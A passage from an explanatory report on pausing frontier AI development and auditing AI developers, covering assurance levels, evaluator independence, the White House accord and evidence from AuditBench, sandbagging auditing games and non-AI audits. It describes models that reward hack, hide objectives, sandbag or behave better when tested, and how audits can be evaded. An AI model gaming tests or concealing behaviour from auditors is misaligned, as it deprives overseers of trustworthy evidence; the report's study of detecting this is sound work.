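Karpf objects that Amodei is asking for a slowdown while Anthropic is winning the race and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Ferguson similarly suspects that AI companies want both regulations that keep out new competitors and permission to coordinate with existing ones.

Alaga and Schuett admit that a leading developer could trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals. A developer that had fallen behind might do the same to catch up. They suggest that developers make their testing methods open to scrutiny and protect whistleblowers, because manipulating a test would probably require several teams to cooperate.

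Whether a pause protects the leading companies depends on which companies it stops. If it applies only to models above a dangerous level of capability, smaller companies can keep improving theirs until they reach that level, and the leaders' advantage shrinks. If it stops every company at its current level, or comes with approval rules that only large companies can afford, the leaders keep their advantage. They may also earn more, because they can keep selling their best models while spending less on replacements. The Coordinated Pausing scheme limits that benefit by making developers restrict access to similar models already on the market. Even Felstead, who wants the law to permit some safety agreements, opposes a general exemption for AI companies.

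Sacks proposes instead that companies slow down on their own, under pressure from product liability and the market. Companies can do more alone than they sometimes imply. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in 2026 without a waiver, and any developer could announce in advance which test result would make it stop. But Anthropic made roughly that kind of promise and later dropped it, partly blaming competition.

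Liability gives a company a reason to take care even if its rivals do not. From December 9, 2026, European rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person does not have to prove negligence. But a company cannot pay out more than it has, so liability deters ordinary accidents better than it deters a catastrophe with damages many times greater than the company's assets.

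### Could researchers stop instead?

Researchers could also try to slow AI down without their employers' agreement. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to stop capability work for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every frontier developer sign too. Those who signed could take leave or insist on doing only safety research. The idea comes partly from biologists who voluntarily stopped trying to create mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

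A website would confirm where each signatory worked and publish the number of signatures at each company, without naming the company. It would reveal the signatories' names only if the pledge took effect. Nobody would have to stop work alone, which would remove one of the main reasons worried researchers keep working. The pledge would also show how many people were willing to make a personal sacrifice, which ordinary open letters do not.

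Employers might dismiss researchers who walked out, and foreign researchers on some US work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might face worse consequences. Nobody has launched the pledge, and the proposal offers no risk-free way to confirm someone's work email address without alerting the employer.

The pledge would take effect only if enough employees signed at each of seven companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The early count of signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* is discouraging, because few employees had signed even though that statement, unlike the pledge, did not require anyone to stop working.

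A commenter on the proposal also objected that progress may depend more on compute than on researchers. The author replied that developers still need their researchers, but that a walkout may not have a major effect for much longer. Anthropic's models already write most of its code. If the most worried researchers walked out, their less worried colleagues could keep the agents running.

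## What does an outside auditor need to give a reliable verdict?

Most plans for verifying a slowdown rely on outside auditors. In Alaga and Schuett's preferred scheme, one auditor would decide when several companies could resume work. To make those decisions reliably, the auditor would need good information and the freedom to report bad news.

### An audit from start to finish

An audit starts with a claim to check. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic published a risk report that covered the danger of letting its models automate AI research. The company judged that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report.

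The auditor then needs a standard to judge the claim by. Brundage and colleagues suggest using the company's own safety policy, the relevant regulations and the industry's best practice. METR could compare the models with an "early warning threshold" that Anthropic had set for itself. A company's own policy is often the easiest standard to apply, but a company can pass by following a weak one.

Next, the auditor gathers evidence. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a lot of other non-public data. In a fuller audit, the auditor also tests the models, repeats some of the company's own tests, reads the records of important decisions and asks staff whether people follow the written rules.

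METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and METR had the right to tell readers if Anthropic did so. Brundage and colleagues would also let a company correct factual errors before publication, but not influence the conclusions.

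Finally, the company should fix what the auditor found. This is currently the weakest step, because METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic act on it.

The first two steps are also harder than they look. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider can confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because it learned in training to game such tests. An auditor can therefore say with more confidence that a company followed its release procedure than that the released model is safe.

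### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, so that readers can tell a quick check from a deep investigation. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; some key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
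| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; compute records; safety documents; staff from several departments | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | The full internals of every model; training data; any decision or member of staff; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything at level 3, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections, with several independent teams | Several million dollars a year |

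Suppose a company has secretly trained a second model and uses it in-house without safeguards. Auditors at level 1 take the company's word for which systems exist, so they might truthfully report finding no sign that the public model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, while the hidden model was very good at them. They could also miss abilities in the public model that take skill to bring out.

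At level 2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can expose sloppy work, cherry-picked results and rules that staff ignore. But the auditors see only samples and assume the company is not actively deceiving them, so they would probably miss the hidden model too.

Level 3 auditors track how the company uses its compute, so they should notice a large secret training run because some chips would have no declared job. The company could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring equipment or getting several parties to collude.

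Level 4 auditors assume that the company will cheat if it can. They test hardware for tampering, pay whistleblowers and try to detect even small secret training runs. They could still miss a completely new trick or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues envision Level 4 audits for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. Compute records would first have to become much more accurate than Dean and Larsen expect.

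Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might be defined as companies that, within the past year, had a system no more than three months behind the best. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

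Money should be a smaller obstacle to a reliable audit than protecting the company's secrets or finding enough qualified auditors. An audit that cost $5 million a year would take half a percent of a $1 billion research budget.

### What outputs cannot reveal

Most outside evaluators have black-box access, meaning they can send a model prompts and read its answers but cannot look inside it. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more access to reach strong conclusions.

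An auditor's tests can miss rare failures. Suppose an auditor sends a model 10,000 prompts and gets no dangerous answers. If the model gave dangerous answers to 3 in 10,000 such prompts on average, the auditor would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none. So the test can rule out a failure rate above that level with roughly 95% confidence, but not a lower one. If customers sent a million similar prompts a day, the model could still give almost 300 dangerous answers daily.

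Even that calculation holds only if the test prompts resemble real ones. Attackers look for prompts that testers have not thought of. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

White-box access, which includes the model's weights, gives an auditor better tools. The auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a dangerous answer more likely, instead of guessing. They can also retrain the model slightly to see whether its refusals were hiding a dangerous ability, or study its internal activity for signs of sandbagging. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, and might include some of the internal activity but not the weights.

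Auditors also need versions of the model without its safeguards. If only a separate filter stops a model from helping with a cyberattack, someone who steals the weights could run the model without the filter.

### Records, in-house systems and staff

An auditor cannot find every danger by examining a single model. A developer also has research prototypes, previews for business partners and in-house tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can be right about the public model and still give a misleading impression of the company. For example, an audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered the research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

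Systems also change after an audit. A developer can make the same weights more dangerous by connecting them to a new tool or loosening a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when those conditions change.

Training and test records can show whether a company left out bad results, and compute records can point to undeclared work. Staff can explain what the documents leave out, such as who really decides on a release or which rules people skip when rushed. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count that against it, as financial auditors already do.

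Companies have good reason to limit access because a leak could give trade secrets to a rival or model weights to a foreign government. Auditors can reduce this risk by working in the company's offices on monitored computers, or by dividing the work so that no one sees everything. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules matter more now that METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic.

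Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that knew them could train its model to pass. One solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer where the auditor's test can run on the company's model without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

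### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that they received company equipment and office space. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions as people make them and talk to employees. An evaluator who works in the building may also come across problems that a visiting auditor would not know to ask about.

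Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to remove some sensitive details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

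That is a reasonable concern for a company that wants to slow the race, but the redactions mean readers can only partly check the verdict. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. Anthropic could reduce this problem without publishing the evidence by showing it to a second evaluator who did not know METR's conclusion.

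### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

A company that can choose its auditor has an incentive to look for a lenient one. Suppose each of five auditors has a 20% chance of approving an unsafe model. If their mistakes are independent and the company can hire all five and publish only the best report, it has a 67% chance of getting at least one approval. If someone else picks one of the five at random, the chance is 20%.

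Anthropic (2026) proposed a remedy for this "evaluator shopping" in its June *Advanced AI Framework*. Government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. Evaluators could then no longer win more work by being lenient with companies. Random assignment suits short audits better than embedded ones, though, because a new team would need months to learn how a company works.

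Payment creates a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but an auditor on a fixed fee may still fear losing the next contract. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. AI auditors may find that limit hard to meet because there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

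In at least one case, Anthropic still follows the usual arrangement, paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. An auditor paid by the developer could not work at assurance level 3, which requires funding from elsewhere. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep consulting strictly separate from auditing.

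The developer can also influence an audit through its scope. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system. She also questions whether a firm can objectively judge controls it helped design. Her company sells AI assurance, so it would benefit from stricter rules on who may provide it, but this does not weaken her warning.

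### The dispute over METR's independence

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no cash from AI companies for its assessments. It relies on donations, and its policy is to avoid conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. It does accept free tokens, the units in which the companies sell access to their models.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Tokens are AI companies' main product and may be worth millions of dollars. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties this close would have to withdraw from an audit.

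Gyges also objects to some of METR's funding. METR received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. The money for that programme came from Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits having no proof.

The most serious objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. METR's staff know this, so they may feel pressure to avoid conflict with the company regardless of their friendships or funding. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR's published disagreement about the early warning threshold is some evidence that it will contradict Anthropic. But METR still agreed that the risk was low, so the disagreement had little consequence for the company. A finding that forced Anthropic to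 delay a profitable model would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

Other evaluators have similar ties. METR is one of twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which published an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of these organisations share funders and staff with one another and with AI companies. For example, Guidelight's chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

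The Forum also has a written standard for independence, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in a second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, that the standard has large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers, for instance, so an evaluator could assess a company while hoping to work there. The standard also does not stop a company from using future access as a reward.

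Cooling-off periods, during which people may not move between auditors and developers, would close part of that gap. But many people who understand frontier models learned about them at frontier developers, and some still own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting people who recently worked for a developer do narrow technical jobs within an audit, while someone without such ties leads it. Several of those colleagues work for evaluation organisations, including METR, and so have a stake in how strict the rules are.

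### Who should run the system?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves most of this to the companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
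2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This structure is sensible because the outside auditor reports to directors and not just to the managers whose work is under review. But the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. As Desai points out, two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

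Brundage and colleagues propose adding an "auditor of auditors", based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit companies on US stock markets. A nonprofit body would write the standards, subject to government approval, and could take away a bad auditor's accreditation. It could respond to new technology faster than a government department, but it would have power only over auditors, not developers.

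Anthropic's June framework would give an agency power over companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These companies' evaluators would see the full risk report, test the most capable models and publish a review with few restrictions beyond confidentiality. The agency could act if a required evaluation was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the evidence showed a significant risk of catastrophe.

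| | White House accord | Auditor of auditors | Agency with power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | The companies | A nonprofit body, with government approval | The law and the agency |
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company, from accredited auditors | The company, or the agency at random |
| What happens if a company ignores a serious finding | The board should intervene, but there is no legal penalty | The body can discipline the auditor, but not the company | Fines, a ban on new releases or limits on existing models |

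Anthropic also lists ways to keep such an agency from abusing its power. The agency might have to go to court before blocking a model, or might have no right to act on its own assessment of the risk. The second safeguard would make the evaluators even more important, because the agency could not overrule a lenient but qualified evaluator that found no serious danger.

A public auditor would avoid that problem, because it would not depend on a developer for its next contract and a company could not dismiss it. Under Anthropic's framework, a government agency should ideally be able to do the whole evaluation itself, and might eventually replace private evaluators. But governments would have to compete with AI companies for experts, and a president who wanted to win a race with China might pressure the agency. Brundage and colleagues prefer a mix of private auditors and public oversight, partly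 because they doubt that governments have the skill and speed to do everything.

The Trump administration has chosen self-regulation for now. The president called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball calls it a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Basu (2026) describes its terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Gyges objects that societies usually allow self-regulation in fields such as films and video games, where government control would threaten free speech, and none of those industries regularly warns that its products could endanger humanity.

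The accord could still be a first step, since its text allows that the measures might one day become law.

### Deadlines and staff

In December, the six companies agreed on deadlines for their promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must hire an outside auditor, form its internal team and publish a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

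The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on December 31, meet every other deadline and release several models before the first audit was complete. The auditors will also start work up to a month before the company must have standards for them to check.

There may not be enough auditors. METR would need 36 people to place six at each of the six companies, but it had about 35 employees in September, according to Gyges, and only some of them evaluate models. Large firms such as Accenture can supply more people, but Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

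Audits can also fall behind model releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a level 2 audit of the earlier model, which takes months, might have ended after its replacement was on sale. Under Anthropic's framework, developers would publish a risk report every six months and evaluators would review it, so a model released just after one report could be in use for half a year before the next.

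A long enough waiting period could give auditors time to finish. METR published its review of Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, 113 days later. Even the 90-day wait that annawang proposes as an eventual maximum would have ended before then.

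## Do audits find hidden faults and change what companies do?

An audit that takes months can still be worthwhile if it finds a fault and someone then fixes it. But a company may ignore a serious fault that an auditor reports, or hire an auditor who cannot find the faults it wants to fix. To study whether auditors can find faults, researchers have hidden some in AI models. The best evidence on whether companies fix the faults auditors report comes from outside frontier AI, including an experiment with Indian factories.

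### Searching for planted faults

Nobody knows how many faults a commercial model has, so it is impossible to work out what share of them an audit caught. An auditing game avoids this problem by having one team train a fault into a model and another team try to find it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to reward hack, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four auditing teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

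That result is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable detection rate. A team also cannot repeat the test once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They also trained the models not to confess.

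The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper AI that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
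| A helper AI that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper AI that writes the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Records of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internal workings, which complicates the argument by Casper and colleagues that auditors need such access to reach strong conclusions. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest quarter of the models, but made little difference or did slight harm on the rest. However, Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to retrain models and read company records, and AuditBench did not test the value of either.

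The agent's success depended as much on how a model had learned its behaviour as on the tools. Some models had learned it from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with chat alone. Nobody knows which group a future frontier model would resemble.

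Extra evidence can make an auditor worse. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and many used those questions to follow false leads. When the hidden behaviour was a strong concern for animal welfare that led models to withhold information, the agent found it in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 37 of 64 with Petri. In another case, the summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agents mistook this for flattery.

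The choice of tool can also greatly affect what an audit finds. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 using a tool that picks out concepts in the model's internal activity, and 15 using the best helper tools. A list of the auditor's tools is therefore poor evidence of what the audit could have caught. The auditor's success rate on planted faults would be more useful.

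These percentages are not estimates for real audits. A stronger agent or an experienced person would probably do better than Haiku. But a fault that someone deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that emerged by accident over a long training run. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since a company would have to investigate nine wrong guesses along with the correct one.

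All 56 models had a hidden fault, so the success rates also don't measure how often the agent would accuse a harmless model. False accusations were common in a game at the UK AI Security Institute, where human auditors looked for models that concealed their abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that the auditors classified only one of five models correctly at first and two of five later. Random guessing would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. If auditors raise false alarms that often, a company can more easily justify ignoring their warnings.

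Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good result may not hold in ordinary use.

### Naming companies in public

Some faults are much easier to find. In May 2017, researchers on the Gender Shades project tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used photographs of members of parliament, with a fairly even mix of men and women and of lighter and darker skin. All three did worst on women with darker skin. The researchers sent their results privately to IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii, which made the products, in December 2017, and named the companies publicly in February 2018.

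*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The "gap" in the table is the difference between a product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
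| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 points |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies' error rates for women with darker skin fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that it influenced them.

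The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence because nobody had run the test on their products in 2017, so they may have improved as well. The researchers also did not choose the named companies at random. Still, the comparison suggests that the named companies' competitors did not all quickly fix the same fault once it was public.

The second test also showed that IBM's claim about its repair was misleading. IBM had repeated the audit itself and reported an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin, but the outside test found a rate of 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, while the outside researchers counted every answer. An auditor who finds a fault should therefore check the repair too.

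Gender Shades had advantages that an audit of a frontier developer may lack. Anyone could buy access to the products, every photograph had a known answer to check the product's guess against, and customers could compare competitors' results side by side. An audit of a research prototype that might deceive its developer has none of these advantages. The improvements were also narrow. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face-recognition software that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the software, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones.

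### An experiment with honest auditors

The companies that Gender Shades tested had not commissioned the audit. But companies usually hire the private auditors who examine them, and the best evidence on how this affects audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required many factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year to measure air and water pollution. Each factory used to choose its auditor and negotiate the fee.

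Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, assigned 233 of them at random to a new system for two years, and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
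2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, although a proper audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but did not know which readings the colleges would repeat.
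4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. For particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when the true figure was 59%, according to Duflo and colleagues. Auditors reported that nearly three-quarters of plants were just below the limit, but back-checks found only 19% there. Such a reading keeps a plant out of trouble and looks more believable than a very low one.

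The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants on the new one. This suggests that at least part of the improvement came from the changed incentives rather than from better auditors.

The new system also reduced average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28%, according to a separate survey of plants in both groups about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. These faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity, at least temporarily, to almost 10% of plants. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

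Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect, though they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee does not stop a factory from bribing the auditor. Back-checks alone leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, because factories still decide whom to hire. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

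Under the old system, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. These rules were not enough to ensure accurate reports while the factory chose and paid its auditor. Cooling-off periods and disclosure rules for AI evaluators may fall short in the same way if developers still choose and pay the evaluators.

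### Which parts would work for AI?

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, because frontier developers can afford to pay into a common fund. Random assignment is harder because there are few evaluators. The Gujarat experiment used 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. If only three organisations can audit a frontier developer, and one has a conflict of interest while another is busy, the third must get the job.

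Back-checks would be easier for AI than for factory emissions in one respect, because a second team can run the same test on a saved copy of the model, which does not change. Emissions vary from day to day, so a second reading may differ even if the first was honest. However, the developer would have to give the second team the same confidential access as the first, so more outsiders could leak something. It could limit this risk by letting the second team repeat only a random sample of the tests.

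Paying for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy, because it requires a correct answer to check the auditor's report against. Nobody can measure whether a model's risk of causing a catastrophe is "low" in the way an engineer can measure how much soot leaves a chimney. Planted faults could partly solve this. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal to test inspectors by randomly changing what they inspect and seeing whether they report the change. For AI, a regulator could add a few models with known hidden behaviours to those an auditor examines, then base the auditor's pay or accreditation on how many of those behaviours it finds. The regulator should also add some harmless models, so that an auditor cannot score well by flagging every model. This test would only measure how well auditors find the kinds of fault that someone has thought to plant.

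The Gujarat reforms also solved a different problem from the one in the auditing games. Auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure pollution but had little reason to do it, and the low fees suggest that some never took readings. An honest AI auditor can still miss a hidden behaviour. Better incentives might encourage AI auditors to work harder and develop better tools, but would not immediately enable them to detect everything that matters.

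The factories responded to a regulator that could shut them down. The White House accord has no legal penalty for a developer that ignores its auditor, so making audits more truthful might change developers' behaviour less than it changed the factories'.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City relied on audits and publicity without a strong regulator. Since July 2023, under its Local Law 144, employers that use certain software to assess job applicants or candidates for promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, for example, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer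 can publish a ratio far below 0.8 and keep using the software without breaking this particular law.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and the required notices to applicants from 13. Some of the 391 may have had no reason to comply, but according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers found 14 audit reports among the 267 employers that had open jobs under the city's jurisdiction, which is also about 5%.

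Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. The law covers software only if an employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Two companies could therefore use the same product and have different duties. A company could avoid an audit by deciding that its recruiters' opinions counted for slightly more than the software's score. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty about what a missing report means.

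Even an employer that has done an audit may prefer to hide it, because publishing it could give an applicant the evidence to bring a discrimination lawsuit. Such a lawsuit can cost much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, which comes to $547,500 a year for one violation. An employer and its auditor may also lack the vendor's data, because employers usually rent their software.

This may be why nearly all the published audits in the students' sample reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with bad results may not have published them. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Many lacked information about applicants' sex or race, which can hide a problem. Suppose software selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. If another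 20 women did not state their sex and the software rejected them all, the true ratio is 0.70.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The auditors also tested the city's complaint hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

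The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But it had relied mainly on complaints, and few people complain about software when they don't know it has assessed them. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of the audits. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the possible violations the state had found. Enforcement may still improve under a new commissioner who, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), has more money, more staff and a more aggressive approach to enforcement in general.

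A law on frontier AI could avoid some of these mistakes. A regulator can check a developer's spending and training compute more easily than how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, so it would have less trouble establishing which developers an audit rule covers. But the same problem could return if, for example, developers could judge for themselves whether a new model was capable enough to trigger Amodei's waiting period.

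### Have outside tests changed frontier models?

Developers have given outsiders early access to many frontier models, but few public records connect a particular finding to a particular change. The clearest of these records involve security flaws and safeguards against misuse.

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. In some circumstances, these would have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed both flaws within one business day of the report. The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to changes. Anthropic said one attack by British testers on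 its safeguards was so effective that it redesigned them instead of just blocking that attack.

In these cases, as in Gender Shades, the testers could demonstrate the fault, the company could repair it without giving up the product, and both could check whether the repair worked. The British testers also had access the public lacked, including to versions of the systems with some protections removed.

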